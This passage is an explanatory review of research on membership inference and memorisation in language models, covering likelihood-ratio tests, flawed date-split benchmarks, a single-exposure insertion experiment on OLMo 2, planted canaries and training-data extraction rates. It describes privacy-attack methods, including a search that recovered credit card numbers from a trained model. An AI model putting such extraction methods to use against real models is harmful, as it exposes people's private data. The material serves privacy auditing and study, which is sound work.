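Their model also assumes that the average confidence of networks not trained on the example equals the true probability. Their measure of overconfidence is then the confidence-based memorisation score divided by that average. Membership inference therefore becomes easier as this measure grows. Lowering confidence only on unseen data widens the difference that a tester can use, while lowering it only on training data narrows that difference.

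Recent results with stronger regularisation fit this distinction. Jebreel and Sánchez found that regularisation or transfer learning removed much of LiRA's advantage without reducing accuracy. Khalil and colleagues found that combining an L2 penalty with dropout on Purchase100 lowered training accuracy from 97.8% to 90.0% but test accuracy only from 87.5% to 87.1%, while the AUC fell from 0.57 to 0.52. Label smoothing raised training accuracy to 99.2%, so the network fitted its training labels more closely even though its targets were less certain.

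## What one exposure does to a language model's confidence

The image classifiers in most of these experiments trained on each picture dozens or hundreds of times. Large language models usually train on billions or trillions of tokens about once, so a single document has far fewer chances to change them, and most membership tests have done badly on them. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They took members from the training set of the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia, and non-members from its test set. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except computer code. On the Pile as a whole, the best test reached only 0.558 for the largest model.

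Members and non-members also share a lot of text. Duan and colleagues split non-member documents into overlapping seven-word sequences and looked for each sequence in the training data. On average, they found 32.5% of the sequences from Wikipedia articles, 39.3% of those from arXiv (an online archive of research papers) and 76.9% of those from code. A model may therefore have trained on many parts of a document that counts as a non-member. Duan and colleagues also changed a few words in members, and the tests confidently classified the new versions as non-members, although the model had trained on nearly all of their text.

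### Benchmarks that differ by date

Many developers do not publish their training data, so researchers often collect members and non-members afterwards. They commonly use text from before the training cutoff as members and later text as non-members. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr tested eight such benchmarks with simple classifiers that never query a model. These classifiers did better than the best published membership test on all eight. The table shows five of the benchmarks.

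| Benchmark | Measure | Best membership test | Classifier without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia pages on events) | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (book extracts) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Gutenberg (older books) | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv, all earlier months against one | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, two adjacent months | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |

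In WikiMIA, the members date from before 2017 and the non-members from after the start of 2023. Checking only whether a page mentions a date from 2023 or later identifies 52.3% of members at a 5% false-positive rate. The 94.7% figure comes from a classifier based on which words occur on a page. Even papers from adjacent months differ. Those from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4", which was released in March, or a formatting command for a conference with a deadline that month.

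On three of the eight benchmarks, the margin was less than one percentage point. But a classifier that never queries the model should do no better than chance, so its success shows that the two sets of documents differ in other ways. The membership tests may still detect some effect of training, but these benchmarks cannot measure how much. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) controls for this by repeating each test on a second model that trained on none of the documents, and counting only how far the test's accuracy exceeds its accuracy on that second model.

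### Counterfactual memorisation

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues extended Feldman's memorisation score to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). Like Feldman's score, counterfactual memorisation compares models trained with and without an example, but it measures performance by the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction is right. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) still uses this definition. For each of three datasets of about 2 million documents, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small language models, each on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had trained on any given document and about 300 had not.

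The highest scores, around 0.6, went to unusual text such as passages in capital letters, recipes with ingredient lists and pages that mix languages. News reports of specific events scored lower, and stock-market reports written from a template scored about 0.04. The hardest documents also scored low, because even the models trained on them predicted them poorly. Near-duplicates lowered the score, as in the fine-tuning experiment by Meeus and colleagues.

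The effect was spread more evenly than in image classifiers. On a set of news articles, the models predicted 47.6% of tokens correctly in their training documents and 31.1% in validation documents, which implies an average score of about 0.165. At some point in training, 99.5% of documents scored above 0.1, but only 15% ever scored above 0.2. The scores are similar partly because each is an average over many tokens. The models also went through their data 60 times and began to overfit after about five passes, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of a single pass.

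Training hundreds of copies of a modern language model would cost far too much. The resulting scores would also describe a training procedure and not one particular model. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, instead used versions of a single model saved during training. Their method, difference-in-differences, comes from economics. For a batch of documents, it calculates

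effect = (change in log-likelihood of the batch) − (change in log-likelihood of validation documents)

where both changes run from just before the model trained on the batch to some later point. Suppose the average log-likelihood per token rises from −2.60 to −2.50 for the batch and from −2.65 to −2.57 for the validation documents. The batch gained 0.10 and the validation documents 0.08, so the effect is 0.02 nats. Comparing only the final values would give 0.07, because the batch was easier from the start. The method assumes that both groups would have improved equally if the model had never trained on the batch.

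Lesci and colleagues applied this method to the Pythia models, whose developers saved a version every 1,000 training steps. Larger models memorised more and retained what they memorised for longer, while the smallest, with 70 million parameters, showed no lasting effect. Each estimate is an average over all the documents in 1,000 consecutive batches, so it cannot show how much a model memorised any one document.

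### A coin flip for each document

In October 2026, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, reported an experiment that measures the effect document by document. They used OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data and the order in which the model trained on them. After 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, the institute had trained the model on another 50 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate steadily to zero, a stage called mid-training. Banaei and colleagues ran this stage again with some new documents in the data:

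1. They collected documents, mainly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They formed 7,814 pairs matched on source, length and how well the model predicted the documents before mid-training.
2. For each pair, a coin flip determined which document to insert and which to hold out.
3. They trained the model on the institute's data in the original order, but with the inserted documents in place of some passages. The inserted documents made up 0.135% of all the tokens.
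4. They compared this model with the one the institute had released, which had the same starting point and the same data in the same order, apart from the replaced passages.

The released model is therefore almost exactly the counterfactual that the definition requires. For each document d, the gain is the difference in average log-likelihood per token, L, between the two models, and the effect of membership is the average difference in gain within a pair:

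gain(d) = L(d, new model) − L(d, released model)

effect = average of [gain(inserted document) − gain(held-out partner)]

The main results come from 4,832 pairs whose inserted document occurred only once. Banaei and colleagues had replaced any inserted document that shared a passage of 40 or more words with the published training data.

One exposure raised the log-likelihood by 0.0221 nats per token. Since exp(0.0221) is about 1.022, a typical token's probability rose by about 2.2%, for example from 0.500 to 0.511. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. The average effect was 40 standard deviations from what random coin flips would produce if insertion made no difference, so chance cannot explain it.

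### One document and a collection

This effect is clear on average but is rarely enough to identify a particular document. Using the gain as a membership test gave an AUC of 0.767. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test found only 3.8% of the inserted documents. If 1 document in 500 were a member, more than 99% of the documents flagged at that rate would be non-members.

The difference in gain within a pair had a standard deviation of 0.0309, which is larger than the average effect. Nearly all the inserted documents gained a little, but few gained enough to stand out. Longer texts help only up to a point. The AUC was 0.587 with the first 16 tokens of an arXiv paper and 0.726 with the first 4,096, but the rest of the paper added almost nothing. Averaging over more tokens reduces the effect of random variation between tokens, but in long papers most of the variation is between whole documents.

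Averaging over many documents does reduce that variation. In a one-sided test at the 5% significance level, the number of pairs needed for 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect) is roughly

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / (effect / standard deviation))²

where 1.645 is the cutoff for significance and 0.842 is the extra margin for 80% power. With an effect of 0.0221 and a standard deviation of 0.0309, n is about 12.1, so 13 pairs are enough. When Banaei and colleagues drew random sets of 13 pairs from their data, the test detected the insertion in 81% of them. This requires a held-out partner for each document and a reference model close to the counterfactual, so it does not mean that anyone can prove a model trained on any 13 documents.

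Some kinds of document were also much easier to identify than others. The last column of the table uses a separate threshold for each source.

| Inserted documents | Effect (nats per token) | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange posts | 0.0251 | 0.962 | 52.0% |
| Older Wikipedia pages missing from the training data | 0.0178 | 0.900 | 12.7% |
| New Wikipedia pages | 0.0182 | 0.874 | 8.5% |
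| arXiv papers | 0.0232 | 0.718 | 5.5% |

The effects are similar, but the gains of StackExchange posts vary much less, so a similar shift is easier to detect. With separate thresholds, the test found 16.5% of inserted documents overall. Dividing each document's gain by an estimate of its random error raised this to 31.4%. Banaei and colleagues added both refinements after planning the study, and some of the thresholds depend on only a few non-members, so these two figures are less certain than the 3.8%.

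### Documents that neither model trained on

The new model also assigned higher likelihood than the released model to held-out documents, which neither model had trained on. Its log-likelihood on held-out arXiv papers was 0.0421 nats per token higher, which is more than the 0.0232 nats that an arXiv paper gained from being inserted. The increase was 0.0107 nats for held-out Wikipedia pages and 0.0066 for held-out StackExchange posts. Ordinary variation between training runs is much smaller. Two of the institute's own runs with different data orders differed by only 0.0001 nats on average.

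The likely cause is that about 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv papers, so the new model had more training in predicting such papers in general. An inserted arXiv paper gained about 0.065 nats in total, and it would probably have gained almost two thirds of that from the other inserted documents alone. This larger part is generalisation rather than memorisation, at least to other papers of the same kind.

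A tester who compares two models without matched non-members would mistake this spillover for membership. Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 arXiv papers, which neither model had trained on, with held-out StackExchange posts. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Using more documents would not help, because averaging reduces random variation but not a difference between sources.

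The spillover also makes individual documents harder to identify because it was uneven, with a standard deviation of 0.0286 in the gains of held-out documents. If Banaei and colleagues had inserted one document instead of thousands, most of this variation would presumably have disappeared, and the document might have been easier to detect. In practice, though, a tester's reference model would usually differ from the model under test in far more than 0.135% of its training data.

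In a smaller experiment, Banaei and colleagues tested how far the effect depends on the exact text. They inserted papers as LaTeX source (the marked-up text from which authors typeset a paper) and measured the gain on text from the PDFs of the same papers. The effect on the PDF text was about 35% of the effect on the source, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 53%. Much of what the model learned from a single exposure therefore seems to be specific to the wording and markup it trained on.

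### Choosing a reference model

No outside tester would have the released model's exact counterfactual. Banaei and colleagues therefore repeated the test with weaker references.

| Reference | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Pairs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data in the same order | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| Same data in a different order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| The model before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
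| None (average loss only) | 0.519 | 1.4% | not reported |

A tester who repeated the training recipe with the data in a different order would do nearly as well as one with the exact counterfactual. That would require the same training data, which few developers publish. The model before mid-training is easy to obtain but much less useful, since it lacks everything the later model learned from the other 50 billion tokens. Without a reference model, the best of several tests had an AUC of only 0.566. These tests mainly measure how difficult a document is, and the documents in each pair were matched for difficulty.

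Unrelated public models are often poor reference models too. Duan and colleagues tried several and found that most worked badly, and so did all of them combined. A good reference model should be trained on similar text but not on the documents being tested, but developers tend to collect as much of the web as they can, so their datasets overlap.

Tests with many specially trained reference models show what is possible without these limits. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) applied LiRA to models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. LiRA compares a model with reference models, some trained on the example being tested and others not. The team trained more than 4,000 reference models on random halves of large web text datasets. Each model was trained on its data once, with about 20 tokens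 per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

With 128 reference models, the AUC was highest for the model with 85 million parameters, at 0.699. It was 0.547 at 489 million parameters, 0.654 at 604 million and 0.553 at about 1 billion. Hayes and colleagues had expected little change with size, and they have no firm explanation for the irregular pattern. When they trained every size on the same 8.3 million documents, the AUC rose consistently with model size. More reference models would hardly have helped, because going from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2% for a 140-million-parameter model.

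Of the 1,000 documents LiRA ranked as most likely to be in that model's training set, only 713 were in it, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. The AUCs in this study are not directly comparable with the 0.767 for OLMo 2, which came from using a reference model with nearly identical training data. But in both studies, a single exposure left a measurable effect that was usually too small or too variable to identify a document.

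### Repeated exposure

Banaei and colleagues also inserted some arXiv papers between 2 and 32 times. The effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies.

| Copies | Effect (nats per token) | Rise in typical token probability | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 2% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 4% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 8% | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 17% | 79% |
| 32 | 0.7258 | 107% | 100% |

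The test began to find most of the inserted papers somewhere between four and eight copies. The detection rates are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level from 2 to 16 copies and 40 pairs at 32 copies, so the threshold depended on one or two held-out papers. If 1 in 500 papers were members, a flagged paper would have only a 13% chance of being one, even with eight copies.

Hayes and colleagues found a similar effect from repeated passes. The AUC was 0.620 for a 44-million-parameter model trained once on a full dataset, and 0.744 when the model was trained twice on half of it, for the same total number of training tokens. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

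### Forgetting during training

At the end of mid-training, documents inserted early in the run had almost the same effect as those inserted late, which could suggest that the model forgets nothing. To check, Banaei and colleagues measured the effect in versions of the model saved every 1,000 updates, or about 2 billion tokens.

| When the document was inserted | Highest measured effect (nats per token) | Share left at the end |
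|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% |

Early documents had a large effect because the learning rate was still high, but most of it then faded, while late documents had a small effect that had little time to fade. Multiplying the two columns gives about 0.018 in both cases, so the early documents' stronger initial effect and greater forgetting nearly cancel. Across all insertion times, 68% of the effect remained after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. The true losses are larger, because the first measurement came about 500 updates after each insertion on average, when some of the effect had already faded.

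The cancellation depends on the learning rate falling steadily to zero. Lesci and colleagues found a recency effect in Pythia, which had most strongly memorised the last documents of its first pass. They measured this at step 95,000 of 143,000, before the learning rate had finished falling. Hayes and colleagues also found that documents from late in training were easier to identify. The lack of a recency effect in OLMo 2 is therefore probably specific to its training schedule, but forgetting occurs in all these models.

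Forgetting was slower in OLMo 2 than in the 100-million-parameter model of Zuo and colleagues, which lost most of its advantage on a passage within 1 to 5 billion tokens. In OLMo 2, 39% of the effect remained after roughly 8 to 13 billion tokens. This fits Lesci and colleagues' finding that larger models retain more, although the two studies also differ in data and learning rates.

### After post-training

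Developers usually train a language model further before releasing it as an assistant. Banaei and colleagues put both models through the institute's full process, which consists of fine-tuning on example answers, training on people's or models' preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

| Stage | Effect (nats per token) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| After mid-training | 0.0221 | 0.767 |
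| After fine-tuning on example answers | 0.0155 | 0.731 |
| After preference training | 0.0199 | 0.708 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.0196 | 0.697 |

About 89% of the average effect remained after post-training, but the AUC kept falling because the effects varied more from document to document. Different documents also showed the strongest effects, and the correlation between effects before and after post-training was just 0.32. The AUC for StackExchange posts fell from 0.962 to 0.745, while the AUC for arXiv papers rose from 0.718 to 0.737. Post-training therefore does little to hide that a model trained on a collection, but it changes which individual documents are easiest to identify.

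These results come from one modestly sized model, and the inserted documents always began at the start of a training passage, which may have made them easier to detect. The experiment also measured a single exposure only during mid-training, not during the much longer pretraining stage before it.

### Tokens that the model still predicts wrongly

A document's average log-likelihood hides differences between its tokens. Two 2026 papers find that, in fine-tuned models, the clearest signs of membership are at tokens the model predicts badly. This fits with gradient descent, which pushes hardest on the correct token where the model gives it a low probability. Another token may still be more probable afterwards, but the correct one has become more likely.

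Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, turned this into a test that needs only the fine-tuned model and the original one. They calculate how much fine-tuning changed the log-probability of the correct token at every position where the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly. The score is the sum of the increases divided by the sum of the decreases. If the increases in a document add up to 30 nats and the decreases to 12, its score is 2.5.

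They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on 10,000 Wikipedia passages for three epochs. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test detected 66.3% of members, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier method and 5.2% for a comparison of average loss with the same original model. Detection depended heavily on how the model was fine-tuned. On news articles, the test detected 82.6% of members when fine-tuning updated all of GPT-2's weights, but only 1.5% with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones.

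Ilić and colleagues also checked how often fine-tuning moved the correct token up in the model's ranking of next tokens. Among wrongly predicted tokens in the Wikipedia experiment, this happened 69.1% of the time in members and 51.8% in non-members, a gap of 17.3 points. Among correctly predicted tokens, the gap was only 4.3 points. This somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because a token that both models already rank first cannot move up. But they found that the test also worked much better on wrongly predicted tokens than on correctly predicted ones.

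Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on 10,000 educational texts. This lowered the average loss per token by 0.393 nats on members and 0.331 nats on non-members, so most of the improvement was not specific to the training documents, as with the spillover in OLMo 2. The largest improvements did not help distinguish members from non-members, because they came from terms that are common throughout the subject.

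The clearest difference was at tokens where the fine-tuned model had a higher loss than the original. Chen and colleagues suggest that when fine-tuning makes common terms more likely, it has to lower the probability of other tokens, and that it does so less for tokens in the documents it trains on. The tokens with higher loss are not quite the same as those of Ilić and colleagues, because a model can still predict a token wrongly after fine-tuning has made it more likely, and can predict a token correctly with less confidence than before.

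Both papers study fine-tuning on small datasets for several epochs, which has a much stronger effect than one exposure. Ilić and colleagues say that applying their test to pretraining data is still an open problem. The OLMo 2 results give some reason to expect that unlikely tokens matter in pretraining too. Combining the gain with a statistic based only on the least likely 20% of tokens raised the AUC from 0.767 to 0.816. But the share of members found at a 1% false-positive rate rose only from 3.8% to 5.0%, and the AUC fell to 0.665 with a variant of the statistic that adjusts for how predictable each position is.

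## Measuring stored text by reproduction and in bits

In the OLMo 2 experiment, one exposure to a document raised the probability of a typical token by about 2%. Such changes multiply over a passage, because a model's probability for the whole passage is the product of its probabilities for each token. This product is the chance that the model will reproduce the passage when it samples text. Its negative logarithm is the number of bits that someone with the model needs to store the passage. Researchers use both quantities to measure memorisation, but they also need to know how well the model would have predicted the passage without training on it.

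### How token probabilities compound

Suppose a model has the same confidence in every token of a 50-token passage, and q is the resulting probability of the whole passage. The chance of at least one exact copy in n independent samples is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Confidence in each token | Probability of the passage (q) | Samples needed for a 95% chance of a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.000014 | 210,000 |
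| 0.90 | 0.005 | 580 |
| 0.95 | 0.077 | 38 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 4 |

If a model's confidence drops from 0.99 to 0.90 per token, a 50-token passage becomes more than 100 times less likely. One exposure, with the effect seen in OLMo 2, would make a passage of that length about three times as likely. But if the model's average loss on the passage was 2.5 nats per token, its probability would still be only about 10⁻⁵⁴, so in practice nobody would ever sample it.

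Many tests replace sampling with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Greedy decoding reproduces a passage if the correct token ranks first at every position, even if its probability is only 0.4 each time and q is about 10⁻²⁰, but fails if the correct token ranks second at even one position.

### Planted random strings

Carlini and colleagues, in *The Secret Sharer*, avoided the problem of predictable text by planting random strings, which they call canaries, in the training data:

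1. Choose a format with blanks, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits. This one has a billion possible versions.
2. Pick one version at random and insert it in the training data.
3. Train the model as usual.
4. Rank all the possible versions by the probability that the model gives them.

The exposure of the planted string is

exposure = log₂(number of possible versions) − log₂(rank)

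With a billion versions, exposure is about 29.9 for rank 1, 10 for rank one million and 1 for the middle rank. The unplanted versions provide the baseline. A model that had not trained on the planted string would be equally likely to give it any rank, so an exposure of 10 or more would occur by chance about once in a thousand times.

In a small model trained on financial news, the planted number, 281265017, ranked first out of the billion possible numbers. It was about 15 times as likely as the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit. The model still would not have produced the number from the opening words alone, because it gave "0" the highest probability as the first digit. *Evaluating and testing unintended memorization in neural networks* (Carlini, 2019) reports that the model completed the number correctly once it had the first four digits. A more careful search, which extends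 the most probable beginnings one character at a time, recovered 16-digit credit card numbers with tens of thousands of queries.

Longer formats have too many versions to rank them all, so Carlini and colleagues measured a random sample, fitted a curve to its log-probabilities and extrapolated.

Exposure varied greatly between models. In Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails, exposure reached only 10 for a string planted 10,000 times among more than a billion training sequences. In a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, exposure was about 10 after one insertion, and four insertions were enough for complete memorisation. Exposure jumped each time the model trained on the string and fell a little in between.

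Carlini also describes tests of differential privacy, in which a strong guarantee left the planted string no more likely than the alternatives. Memorisation almost disappeared even when the researchers added too little noise for any formal guarantee. The guarantee sets an upper limit on what a model could reveal, while exposure gives a lower limit on what it does reveal.

Only someone who controls the training data can plant canaries, and random digits differ from most of the text people worry about models memorising. The method is better for comparing training procedures than for estimating how much ordinary text a model has memorised.

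### Prompting with the start of a passage

For ordinary text, researchers prompt the model with the beginning of a training passage and check whether it produces the rest. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the prompt is 50 tokens long and the target is the next 50. The standard test uses greedy decoding and requires an exact match. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), AI companies also use this test in the reports that accompany new models.

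Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced the yes-or-no result with a probability. A passage counts as extractable with n samples and probability p if

n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

A program can compute q without drawing samples by running the model once over the true passage and multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens. To check this method, Hayes and colleagues drew 1,000 samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages and found that the passages appeared about as often as the formula predicts.

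The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model had a 16.2% chance of producing all 50 target tokens of one passage when it sampled from the 40 most likely tokens at each step. Four samples would give a better than even chance of at least one copy, and 17 would give a 95% chance. Greedy decoding did not reproduce the passage because the 37th token ranked second, while all the others ranked first. Hayes and colleagues found that greedy decoding underestimated extraction most in larger models and for text that occurred often in the training data.

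### Recent extraction rates

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) measured extraction from three open models, with about 1,000 prompts per collection of training text and ten samples per prompt.

| Model | Samples that reproduced the next 50 tokens | Prompts with at least one copy in ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Comma | 2.15% | 3.1% |
| DFM, same collection | 1.93% | 2.9% |
| DFM, second collection | 1.04% | 2.5% |
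| OLMo 3 | 1.28% | 1.8% |

If every passage had a 2.15% chance of being copied in each sample, ten samples per prompt would produce at least one copy for about 20% of prompts. The figure for Comma was 3.1%, so most copies came from a few passages, which the model reproduced in about seven samples out of ten.

These were mainly passages that occurred many times in the training data. Comma reproduced the passage in 0.9% of samples when it occurred once, 1.1% when it occurred two to nine times, and 48.5% when it occurred ten times or more. The last group accounted for nearly 60% of the copies but contained only 26 of the 1,000 passages, so the 48.5% is a rough figure.

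Earlier estimates of the share of training sequences that language models memorise range from 0.1% to 10%, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). The paper also points out that a model may have memorised a text even if an attempt to extract it fails.

### Separating copies from good predictions

A successful extraction does not prove memorisation either. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a training document containing a question about the value of 2¹⁰⁰. A model that can calculate will produce the right digits whether or not it trained on that document. They also trained small models on carefully deduplicated web text. As the training set grew, the extraction rate on training text fell until it almost exactly matched the rate on unseen text. They conclude that the remaining successful extractions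 came from generalisation.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, argue that extraction can still be good evidence of memorisation if researchers apply the same test to comparable text that the model did not train on. Without this comparison, even a test that doesn't measure memorisation can seem to succeed. For example, when they asked an OLMo 2 model to repeat a passage from the prompt, it did so exactly for 70.1% of training passages and 70.6% of passages it had not trained on.

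They then tested the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from pages dated after its training cutoff. Each prompt was 50 tokens long.

| Tokens to reproduce | Success on training passages | False-positive rate from later passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the apparent ten-token extractions could therefore be ordinary prediction. At 50 tokens, the apparent false positives all came from a single passage, which turned out to be in the training data.

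Cooper and colleagues also used passage probabilities instead of greedy decoding. They set a threshold that only about 0.1% of later passages exceeded, then subtracted this 0.1% from the share of training passages above it. By this measure, the model had memorised 2.64% of the 50-token continuations but only 1.06% of the ten-token ones. The 50-token threshold can be very low because hardly any unseen passages have even a slight chance of an exact match. However, the two sets of pages differ in date, a weakness that spoiled many membership benchmarks. If pages about 2024 are harder to predict for reasons other than being unseen, the false-positive rates are too low.

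The results for OLMo 2 are consistent with those of Morris and colleagues, whose small models were trained on far more text than they could store, with no passage repeated. Larger models can store more, and their training data usually contain many repeated passages. Cooper and colleagues add that supposedly unseen text may have near-duplicates in the training data, which makes extraction seem less reliable than it is.

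### A correction for common phrases

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* describes a cheaper correction, which needs only the model under test and a sample of its training text. For a prefix p and a continuation s, it has two conditions:

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

Here P(s) is the probability of s averaged over randomly chosen prefixes (5,000 in the paper). The first condition selects continuations the model is likely to reproduce. The second removes those that are also likely after many other prefixes.

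Suppose a model gives each of two names a probability of 0.3 after its original prefix. One is a well-known country, whose average probability after random prefixes is 0.001. The other is an obscure club, whose average is 0.000001. The ratios are 300 for the country and 300,000 for the club. If the threshold n is 1,000, only the club counts as memorised.

To test the metric, the researchers retrained a small GPT-2 model 50 times, each time leaving out one passage of its training data. The logarithm of the ratio correlated at 0.71 with the effect of leaving the passage out. They then applied the metric to the OPT and Llama models. In the largest models, 55% to 90% of the continuations that met the first condition failed the second. The failure rate was highest for four-token names. Even among 50-token continuations that each occurred only once with their prefix in the training data, about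 40% failed.

These percentages depend on n, which the researchers set separately for each model using examples that are easy to predict. Setting n this way does not guarantee any particular false-positive rate. The metric also corrects only for text that is common in general. The digits of 2¹⁰⁰ are very unlikely after a random prefix, so a model that calculated them would have a huge ratio and seem to have memorised them. A slogan that a model has memorised from thousands of pages might fail the test because it is likely in many contexts.

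### Memorised passages that are too unlikely to sample

Cooper and colleagues also measured how much of particular books Llama 3.1 70B had memorised. They paired each of four books in its training data with a book that the same author published after the training cutoff. They calculated the probability of every overlapping 50-token stretch, given the 50 tokens before it. For each pair, they set the threshold for memorisation at the highest probability of any stretch in the later book, excluding quotations from older works.

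The thresholds were probabilities between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, which a passage would have if each token had a probability of about 0.29 to 0.38. Almost none of the book *Killer Instinct* was above the threshold. The table shows how much of the other three books was above it, and how much was above a threshold 100,000 times as high.

| Book | Share above the threshold | Share above the higher threshold |
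|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

One later book is a small basis for comparison and does not give a false-positive rate. But the shares fell by less than a fifth at the much higher threshold, so most of the text that passed the lower one was not borderline.

Nobody could realistically obtain most of this text by sampling from the model. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ samples for a 95% chance of a copy. With a more realistic limit of 100,000 samples, a passage needs an average token probability of about 0.81 for the same chance. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* met this standard, or 18.7% if a copy could differ by up to five tokens. Cooper and colleagues therefore suggest reserving the term "extractable memorisation" for text that exceeds the baseline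 and can be obtained with a realistic number of samples.

### Code length

Measurements in bits include memorised text that nobody could extract. A model that predicts a text well can compress it. With arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, a text to which the model assigns probability P takes about −log₂ P bits, which is the model's total loss on the text converted from nats to bits. A 50-token passage takes 7.6 bits at a confidence of 0.90 per token and 0.7 bits at 0.99.

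Some of this compression comes from general knowledge of the language. Morris and colleagues therefore use a reference model to represent the general data distribution, and define unintended memorisation as what the model under test, the target, adds to it:

unintended memorisation = code length with the reference − code length with both models

In the formal definition, code length is the length of the shortest program that outputs the text. No algorithm can calculate this in general, so they estimate it from the models' probabilities. When both models are available, they use whichever gives the text the higher probability:

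code length with both models ≈ −log₂ max(P_target, P_reference)

If a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 150 with the target model, its unintended memorisation is 50 bits. If it takes 230 bits with the target, the reference's 200-bit code is shorter, so the result is 0 rather than −30.

For a 50-token passage, a saving of 50 bits could mean that the target model gives every token a probability of 1/8 instead of 1/16. The chance of sampling the whole passage is still only 2⁻¹⁵⁰. Morris and colleagues could not extract any training sequences from some models, although a simple membership test based on loss worked very well on them.

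Because the estimate is never negative, random differences between the models can look like memorisation. Suppose two unseen passages each take 200 bits to encode with the reference model, while one takes 190 and the other 210 with the target model. The estimates are 10 bits and 0 bits, an average of 5, although the target model has no advantage overall. Researchers can check for this by calculating the same estimate on held-out text.

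### Capacity on random strings

To measure how much a model can store, Morris and colleagues trained models on random tokens, which contain no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. If a trained model could encode a sequence in fewer bits, the saving had to come from memorisation. They did not need a reference model because the true distribution was known.

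In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2-style models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters on increasingly large sets of random strings. The models memorised small sets completely, but with larger ones the total stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For example, a model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 35,700 sequences. At the same rate, a model with a billion parameters could store 450 megabytes, although that model would be far larger than any they tested on random strings.

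Training with 32 bits of precision per parameter instead of 16 raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. All these figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most information.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the measurement in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, using a small model that they had already trained on Wikipedia text. When they updated all 2.2 million parameters, the model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000. With LoRA, it stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. About 37,000 LoRA weights stored 3.06 bits each when added to the feed-forward layers, but 2.03 when added to the attention layers.

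Tan and colleagues also compared two ways of teaching a model three-digit addition. At the same accuracy, training on example answers stored about three times as much information about particular examples as GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards correct answers. When they planted two-digit secrets in the data, training on example answers stored 92% of the secrets' bits, while GRPO stored none. With GRPO, a model can learn a secret only if it happens to sample it and receives a reward.

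### Data beyond a model's capacity

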